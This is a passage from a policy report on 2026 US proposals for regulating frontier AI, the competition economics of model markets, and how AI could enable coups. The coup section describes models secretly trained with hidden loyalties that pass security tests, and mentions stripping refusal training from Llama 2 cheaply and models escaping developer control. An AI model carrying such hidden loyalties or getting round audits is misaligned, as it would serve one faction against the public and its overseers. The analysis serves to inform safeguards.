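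The framework sets out several options for stopping a dangerous model. Under the stricter ones, an agency could bar a company from releasing more models if the company had not published its reports, or if its evaluator had too little time or access to do the job. Under the less strict ones, the agency would have to go to court.

In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The draft does not list automated research, the framework's fourth danger.

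Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report such a risk. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model, but could not order the suspension itself. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft also bars every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Because the test concerns future harm, officials could seek a suspension before a disaster happened, but they would have to convince a judge that one was close.

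Commerce Secretary Lutnick would probably have failed that test in June, because his main public evidence was the bypass in Amazon's report, which gave attackers nothing new. The draft would therefore protect Anthropic, its competitors and anyone who relies on their models from a shutdown like the one in June. It would do little about the Pentagon's blacklist, because refusing to buy a model is not the same as suspending it.

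The draft would allow AI companies to pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator on a fixed fee still has a reason to please a client that might hire it again. Anthropic's framework acknowledges that companies may shop around for a lenient evaluator and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random.

The draft would also override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. One of the affected laws is SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. In June Anthropic said that Congress should override state law only if the federal rules at least matched the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework, and only on the subjects those rules covered. The draft seems to meet the second condition but less clearly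 the first, since it takes one of the mildest options for blocking a model. Anthropic could reply that the public would still gain something, because SB 53 gives California no power to block a dangerous release.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier companies had gone. He thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### Who has to wait while officials and companies argue

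The main difference between the two is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary stop a model before the company argues its case, while Anthropic's draft keeps the model available until the government has persuaded a judge. The Secretary's power also covers development and internal use, so it could stop a training run.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the limits on this power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Companies would be better protected than Anthropic was in June, but if a model brought in $20 million a day, a mistaken provisional order that ran its full length would still cost its developer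 $900 million.

The FRONTIER Act would also forbid other federal officials from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The ban would not apply to an official who gave a different reason, such as export control. Anthropic's draft appears to close this gap, which may be one reason the company wrote it.

The penalties are much heavier than California's. A developer could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation, so one violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, or 3.65 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion. The maximum for defying an emergency order is $10 million a day.

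The standard that evaluators would apply is less strict than it sounds, because a developer's safeguards would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. For example, a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would have an expected loss of $1 billion, so it could pass if it was likely to bring $5 billion in benefits. The most valuable models could therefore be allowed the largest risks. However, evaluators would have a reason to be careful, because they could lose their licences for failing to identify inadequate protection in a model they had verified.

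The bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. It would not have settled the dispute over whether the Pentagon could use Claude in autonomous weapons.

The Senate negotiators were considering a broader duty for developers to take reasonable care to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof or send in government auditors, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Government auditors would not need to please the company, but the government may struggle to hire people who understand the models. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have to block a release, and no text was public in mid-September, according to Stan's *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026).

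### Charters and bans

Jayapal's framework is the closest of these proposals to the licensing Altman asked for in 2023, though it goes much further. Congress would have to approve the charter of any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve charters for smaller companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies would have to renew their charters every ten years, high-risk systems would need approval before release, and boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate.

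Jayapal also wants to break up the largest companies. Her proposal would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, which would hurt Amazon and Google because they run cloud services and develop models. A ban on cross-shareholdings might also force the two companies to sell their stakes in Anthropic. If these rules worked, they would reduce the power of incumbents more than any of the other bills would. But requiring every start-up to get a charter would create the kind of barrier that Andreessen described, and a company worth $1 billion would need lobbyists to get its charter through Congress. A hostile majority could also use the renewal vote to punish a company for its politics.

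The AI Kill Switch Act would require much less. Companies would have to keep a way to shut down their advanced systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running despite attempts to shut it down. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the ban would cover existing models, because Anthropic's staff use Mythos 5 in their research and OpenAI's agents have shown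 that they can break into another company.

### Why companies might prefer a promise

On 29 September leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump at the White House. It calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Trump called it "morally binding". According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord sets no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use.

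The accord required very little change from some signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to independent evaluators, as Eastland notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. A company can also abandon a promise if a competitor pulls ahead, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would be fined for every day it failed to comply.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly and set standards for the industry. A start-up that might later have to meet those standards does not attend the meetings. Competitors who coordinate also risk breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI lobbied in the same quarter for protection for companies that share safety information. Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026), though he thought this was better than companies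 grading only their own.

Signing might also have reduced the pressure for a law. Eastland describes the accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules. But the accord says it "may make sense to codify" the measures eventually (CNA, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*). It also committed Trump to outside audits that his former adviser David Sacks had dismissed as "pseudoscience", so members of Congress who want compulsory audits can now cite the president's commitment.

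Companies still had reasons to want a statute after the accord. The accord is a promise, so it leaves state laws in force, places no duties on competitors who did not sign, and would not stop another order like the one in June. Anthropic had the most reason to care about another order. Less than three weeks after Amodei signed the accord, the company was known to be circulating a bill.

### Lobbying and election spending

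Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying between July and September, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each amount was a record for the company. A watchdog group put the combined total at $7.5 million rather than $5.8 million because the companies use different accounting methods. The increases are large, but the sums are not unusual for big technology companies, since Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter.

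Far more money went into elections than into lobbying. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of the year, bringing its nine-month total to $5.64 million (PYMNTS, *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, 2026). It gave about seven times that total to Public First Action, a political group that supports stricter oversight, supplying half of the group's $80 million (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). Meta announced plans to spend $65 million on state elections through two groups of its own (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026).

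The main group on the other side is Leading the Future, the fund that Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped launch in 2025. It wants a single national policy that leaves developers more freedom. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are independent of the groups linked to them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
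| Reported spending on the midterms | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates it backed who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |
| Race for Alex Bores's seat | $15 million for Bores, who lost | $8 million against him |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, so the figures do not show that it spent its money better. Some of the winners may not vote as it hopes. So many OpenAI employees objected to its defeat of Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, that Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million.

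Companies have been vaguer about particular bills than about regulation in general. OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, and in June it published a blueprint for this. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, urged Congress in September to choose "meaningful action over policy perfection" and said several serious proposals were circulating. His remarks would fit support for almost any of the moderate bills. Two technology trade groups backed the Great American AI Act, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, objected to its override of state laws.

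Anthropic said more about what it wanted, but did not support every compromise. Disagreements with the company held up the Senate negotiators' bill at one stage, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic thought the bill too weak or too costly without knowing what the disagreements were.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Bills that the current Congress does not pass before the new one meets in January will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

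| Measure | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced on 23 July and sent to two committees; Trahan was rewriting it in November |
| Other parts of the Great American AI Act | Eleven bills cleared committee in July; none had reached the House floor by 17 September |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulating privately in early November |
| Senate negotiators' bill | No public text in mid-September |
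| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced on 23 July; its sponsor plans to press for it in the new Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in both chambers in September |
| Jayapal's charter framework | Published on 1 October; not yet a bill on 28 November |

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI, but he signed the accord two weeks later.

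State law is now the hardest point to settle. Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and Obernolte had not agreed to it. The narrower override removes much of what companies hoped to get in return for accepting federal audits. It may also cost the bill Republican votes, since a single national rule was one of its main attractions for the party. Bullock (2026) wrote in July, in *Congress Should Do Something*, that the Great American AI Act was the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but that its sweeping override would make it do more harm than good. The revision responds to that objection but makes the bill harder to pass.

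Delay has become riskier for the companies. Democrats took full control of six more state governments, and several of the new officials promised to regulate technology. A developer that opposed a modest federal law in 2025 may soon face a stricter one, more state laws, or both.

A ban on superintelligence is more likely to get a hearing than before. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan campaigns for one, and Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves until safeguards are in place. Passing a ban would be harder. On 4 December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in Congress even on the milder proposals, and Trump has called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax". For now the ban may matter mainly in negotiations, because it makes compulsory audits and 45-day emergency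 orders look moderate to the companies that would have to comply with them.

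## What restriction does to competition and to political control

None of the federal bills of 2026 would give one organisation sole control of frontier AI. A centralised project would, and so could a licence that only one company can afford. Economists can estimate fairly easily what customers lose when only one seller remains. The political loss is harder to measure because it depends on how many people could still refuse to help someone misuse the technology.

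### What a monopoly costs its customers

Suppose demand for a frontier model is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the number of units of use that customers buy at price P. Each unit costs the seller 20. Full competition would push the price down to 20, and customers would buy 80 units.

A monopolist can choose its price. Its profit is (P − 20) × Q, or (80 − Q) × Q, which is largest when Q is 40. It therefore charges 60 and earns 40 × 40 = 1,600. That money comes from customers who would have paid 20 a unit under competition. The monopolist also sells 40 fewer units. Customers valued those units at between 20 and 60 each, more than the 20 they cost to supply, so society loses a surplus of ½ × 40 × 40 = 800.

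With two or three sellers, the result depends on how they compete. If their models are interchangeable and each has plenty of chips, any seller can win all the customers by charging slightly less, so two sellers are enough to bring the price down to 20 (Bertrand competition). If each seller first has to decide how much computing capacity to build, it will build less to keep the price up (Cournot competition). The table shows this second case and leaves out the cost of training the model.

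| Sellers | Price | Units sold | Profit per seller | Lost surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Two | 46.7 | 53.3 | 711 | 356 |
| Three | 40 | 60 | 400 | 200 |
| Very many | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Lost surplus increases most when a restriction removes the last competitor. Cutting the field from two developers to one would add 444 to the lost surplus, while cutting it from ten to three would add about 174.

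Open-weight models also limit what a closed seller can charge. Suppose anyone can run an open model for 20 a unit, and every customer values it at 10 less than the closed one. If the only closed seller charges more than 30, its customers switch, so it charges 30, sells 70 units and makes a profit of 700. If customers value the open model at 30 less, the closed seller can charge 50 and make a profit of 1,500. Once the gap in value reaches 40, the open model no longer affects the price. With a gap of 10, banning the open model would raise the closed seller's profit by 900, even though the ban would remove no closed competitor.

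A regulator could instead cap the monopolist's price. A cap of 30 would also lead to sales of 70 units and reduce the lost surplus from 800 to 50. A cap of 20 would eliminate the lost surplus, but the monopolist could never recover the cost of training. The regulator therefore has to know the monopolist's costs, which the monopolist has reason to exaggerate.

Price caps also leave a seller other ways to hurt its customers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a company that sells AI access to app developers while offering its own competing app. Such a company can disadvantage these developers without raising the price they pay, for example by giving them slower service. According to the paper, software for switching between models may make it easier for them to leave.

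### How concentrated the market would be anyway

Sellers have to pay for training out of the profits in the table. If a competitive model cost 500 to train, two sellers could make money but a third could not. At 1,000, only one could. Economists call this a natural monopoly because no law is needed to keep the others out.

High training costs are also an argument for a single project. If training costs 500, a second developer spends more than the 444 of lost surplus it recovers, so the country as a whole would do slightly better with one developer. Customers would still be 622 worse off unless somebody capped the price. The calculation also excludes any improvements that rivals push each other to make.

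Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, saw a growing tendency towards natural monopoly. They cited an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models had roughly tripled each year, so a market of fixed size could support fewer and fewer developers. But the market was growing too, and they could not tell whether it would grow faster than spending. At the time, competition was so fierce that many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. This is close to Bertrand competition, in which firms undercut each other until price equals marginal cost.

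So far, the market has grown fast enough for rivals to enter. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described OpenAI's GPT-4 as the clear market leader. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, and Musk's xAI had reached third place on a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), OpenAI's market share fell from 65 to 34 per cent in three years.

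The same paper reports that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the usual measure of concentration, fell by 54 per cent, from 4,558 to about 2,090. The index adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. The paper calls the new level moderately concentrated, which is correct under the American merger guidelines of 2010, but the 2023 guidelines call anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. The four largest firms still had 81 per cent of the market.

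*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, points out that any judgement about concentration depends heavily on where one draws the market's boundary. In 2024, for example, laboratories were competing fiercely to sell models, while Nvidia controlled an estimated 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, according to Korinek and Vipra. AI companies that rent computers from the same cloud company, and have it as a shareholder, may also compete less than they appear to.

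Concentration could rise again. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a loop in which more users give a company more data, which improves its model and attracts more users. Once training relies heavily on human feedback and machine-generated data, the loop pushes the industry towards natural monopoly even if nobody behaves unfairly. Korinek and Vipra worry less about this loop because user data is not the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that companies behind the leader can benefit if extra data soon stops helping much. Market shares so far fit their view, since concentration fell as developers came to rely on human feedback and machine-generated data.

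Open-weight models might keep a large part of the market cheap. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which a frontier training run costs $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030, while reproducing an older, "good enough" model costs about $5 million. In that scenario, most customers use open models, and a minority with difficult work pay for closed frontier models.

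*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that users already pay several times as much for closed models as for open ones, although the open ones are close behind in ability. It infers that switching is expensive, and adds that some customers want a supplier they can hold responsible. Customers therefore seem to value closed models more than the difference in ability would suggest. Open models also aren't always cheaper. When Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, reached frontier-level ability, its price rose accordingly, and it offered no clear saving over its closed competitors.

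Without new restrictions, frontier AI would probably remain a market with a few large sellers and cheaper open models below them, though rising training costs could still reduce the number of sellers. A restriction would harm customers most if it removed the open models or the last strong challenger.

### Keeping the best model in-house

A monopolist that sells its model still benefits its customers, who gain a surplus of 800 in the example. If the company kept the model to itself, customers would lose that 800 and the company would give up 1,600 in profit. Keeping it therefore makes commercial sense only if the company's own use of the model is worth more than 1,600.

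Using the model for AI research could be worth that much. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a laboratory with better internal models builds the next model faster. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its unreleased model speeds up its research by 50 per cent, while the public model its rivals use speeds up theirs by 20 per cent. In a year, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 1.5 years at the old pace, and the rivals make 1.2 years' worth. The lead therefore grows by 3.6 months a year and doubles in 20 months. If the leader sold everyone its better model, the lead would stay at six months.

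The loop works this way only if progress doesn't get harder too quickly. Rivals can also catch up by hiring the leader's staff. But the example shows why a developer might rationally refuse to sell its best product even when customers would pay a lot for it.

Developers lose less by withholding their models from customers when chips are scarce. Leicht points out that serving another AI customer takes a lot of compute, whereas another copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing. A developer that serves fewer customers therefore has more chips for its own research. He doesn't expect greater efficiency to end the shortage, because efficiency gains make last year's abilities cheap while the newest models keep getting more expensive to run.

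In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, expects companies to use the most advanced systems internally before anyone else can. One of its worries is that a company could build up a great deal of power this way without outsiders noticing. This could happen without a legal monopoly, even while several public models compete on price.

Gaps between internal and public models date back to at least August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, about seven months before releasing it. Anthropic's gap in 2026 was more open-ended because the company had no plans to release "Model 2", which its staff were using heavily. Safeguards also create a gap, since Anthropic's researchers can use Mythos 5 for work that Fable 5 passes to a weaker model.

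None of this shows how large the gap is. Model 2 might be slightly better at programming than the models on sale, or a year ahead of them. A company could also gain a large advantage from a modest improvement by running thousands of copies at once. For outsiders to judge, the company would have to publish the internal model's scores on the tests it uses for public models, and the share of its compute that goes to internal research.

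### How control of AI could become control of a country

People who try to seize power illegally have always needed helpers. In August 1991 hard-line Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and planned an assault on the Russian parliament building. The KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to carry it out, and the coup collapsed within three days of starting.

Advanced AI could remove this obstacle even in an established democracy, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They describe three dangers:

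- **Systems loyal to a leader.** A president or general could replace staff and soldiers with AI that obeys only that person.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone inside an AI project could secretly train a model to serve them. It might pass every security test, enter military service and later help its real master take over.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group could be the only one with superhuman help in hacking, weapons design, persuasion or planning, and use it to gain power until a coup became possible.

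Replacing people with AI matters because any one of them could make the plot fail. Suppose an illegal order needs 20 officials, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that all 20 go along is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If AI does all but three of the jobs, the chance rises to 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. Seventeen copies of one model would not provide 17 independent chances of refusal, because they would probably all obey or all refuse. Real officials influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but a plot with fewer participants is clearly easier to keep together.

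The similarity of the copies could also help, because if a developer trained a model to refuse illegal orders, every copy might refuse, even when a frightened soldier would obey. But the September ruling against Anthropic makes this safeguard harder to rely on, because it let the Pentagon exclude a supplier for building in limits.

Congress could meet the Pentagon's objection to companies setting such limits by defining in law a few orders that military AI must refuse, such as using force to stop a legislature from meeting. Requiring only human involvement in military decisions, as Trump and Xi agreed to do in November, would do less because one loyal appointee could satisfy that rule.

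Restrictions on AI development do not create all three dangers, since an army could buy obedient systems even in a competitive market. But a centralised project directly creates exclusive access, and any gated release does so to a lesser degree. Project Glasswing shared Mythos among about 50 organisations, which was much safer in this respect than giving it to one office. Hidden loyalties also do more damage when there are few developers, since a single compromised model might run most of the government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

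A race with China could make matters worse. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing to build superintelligence would have to work quickly and in secret, so the public would have no say in who controlled it. Legislators would then have to design checks on a project they barely knew existed.

All of this is a forecast, since armies and ministries still depend on human staff and a model that finds software flaws is far from able to take over a state. Of the routes to political control, exclusive access to hacking ability probably needs the least further progress in AI, because Mythos could already find serious flaws in every major operating system. A group with that access could attack a rival's communications or an election authority's computers without military robots.

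### The case for limiting access

Wider access would weaken anyone who wanted to monopolise AI, but it could also arm terrorists and criminals. Toh and Jain argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) that access should narrow as models become more capable. A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor, update or withdraw the copies. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection, since researchers removed that training from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with less than $200 of compute.

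Toh and Jain would keep small teaching models open to everyone. Researchers and businesses might have to register for stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models. Public safety institutes or an independent standards body would set the tiers. This would partly answer the complaint that Anthropic chose who could defend themselves first. However, whoever wrote the rules could still favour established companies.

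They acknowledge that open weights also have benefits, such as independent auditing and less dependence on a few suppliers. Their strongest evidence is against publishing the weights of dangerous models, not against selling wide access to them. A company could serve millions of customers on its own computers and still cut off the criminals it detected. That would avoid much of the economic harm of a restriction, but it would leave control with the company and any government able to command it. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight. People who hold a copy of the weights, including any criminals, can't be cut off this way.

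Competition between private companies doesn't give voters control over frontier AI if no regulator can stop those companies. Companies that compete for customers can also lobby together against liability for accidents. Korinek and Vipra write that if AI became dangerous enough, governments might have to sacrifice some of the benefits that competition brings to consumers.

These arguments support public authority over AI companies, but they do not settle whether the government should run the technology. A regulator that can halt five companies' models but not use them has fewer ways to abuse its power than a president who controls the only project. The regulator could still bully companies, as the events of 2026 suggest, but it would need their cooperation to use their systems for its own purposes, and their employees could object publicly.

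### What each safeguard would stop

| Safeguard | Most useful against | Little use against |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Undisclosed internal models, weak security and some hidden loyalties | A leader who openly orders obedient systems |
| Divided authority | One person acting alone | Several officials who all depend on the same leader |
| Guaranteed access | A growing research lead and exclusive abilities | Hidden loyalties, which shared models would spread |
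| Whistleblower protection | Secrets that employees know | Abuses that only AI systems have seen |
| Expiry dates | Restrictions that outlast their purpose | A seizure of power before the date |

Audits have to begin well before a product launch. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticises safety policies that concentrate on testing a model just before public release. An auditor who followed that schedule would never examine a model like Model 2, which has no release date. The continual assessments in the FRONTIER Act and the reports on internal models in Anthropic's framework would work better. To look for hidden loyalties, auditors would also need the training data and records of who changed the model. Even then they could not prove that a loyalty was absent, so a clean audit should not be enough to put one company's model in charge of an army.

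Divided authority could mean that changing whom a model obeys requires approval from the company's security staff, its board and an outside body. This would stop a rogue engineer and perhaps a rogue chief executive. It works less well inside a government if one person can dismiss everyone who must approve the change. Giving one of the vetoes to a court or to the opposition party in Congress would provide a real check, but it would slow decisions in an emergency.

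Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders prompt access to the leading companies' most capable tools, because that would weaken the feedback loop. They note that OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which gave those companies an advantage over their competitors. American utility law bars utilities from charging similar customers unreasonably different prices, and it offers a model for preventing this. An AI rule would also have to cover speed, usage limits and which version of the model each customer gets.

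For research, Congress could require a company to offer a new model to vetted rivals within 60 days of first using it in its own laboratory. In the earlier example, where the lead grew by 3.6 months a year, each new model would then add only about 18 days to the lead. But a careless rival would get the same help as a careful one, and thieves would have more possible ways in. The vetting would therefore have to test a rival's security, and someone other than the leading company would have to do it.

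Legislatures also need access to restricted models so that they can oversee the executive. A congressional committee with only public models could struggle to do this if the executive had much better ones, because officials could produce plans and legal arguments faster than the committee could check them. Congress would need systems that the president could not switch off, preferably bought from a different developer in case the executive's supplier had built a hidden loyalty into its models.

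Smaller countries cannot rely on an American law to protect their access. Leicht suggests that they offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of frontier access. A company that broke the contract could be left with an expensive data centre and no power, so it would have a strong reason to lobby against any order from Washington to break it. This would give an ally some leverage, though probably not enough to overcome a determined president.

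Whistleblower protection costs little and works well while laboratories and ministries employ many people who understand what their systems do. It should cover dangerous conduct that is still legal, because the law does not yet address much of what AI can do. Employees on a secret project would also need a lawful way to report such conduct to Congress. As AI takes over more of the work, fewer people will witness an abuse. Requiring tamper-proof records of the instructions senior staff give to AI systems would preserve some evidence for the auditors.

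An expiry date forces the people who benefit from a restriction to argue for it again. In the monopoly example, society loses another 800 for each period that an unnecessary restriction lasts. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would last 45 or 90 days, short enough to prevent a lasting monopoly. Forethought allows its international project five years after AGI, which might be long enough for several generations of models. An expiry date works only if somebody can enforce it. If one project had the only superhuman AI, its leaders could ignore the date. Outsiders would therefore need their own access and vetoes from the beginning, while the project still depended on chips, money and staff that they could withhold.
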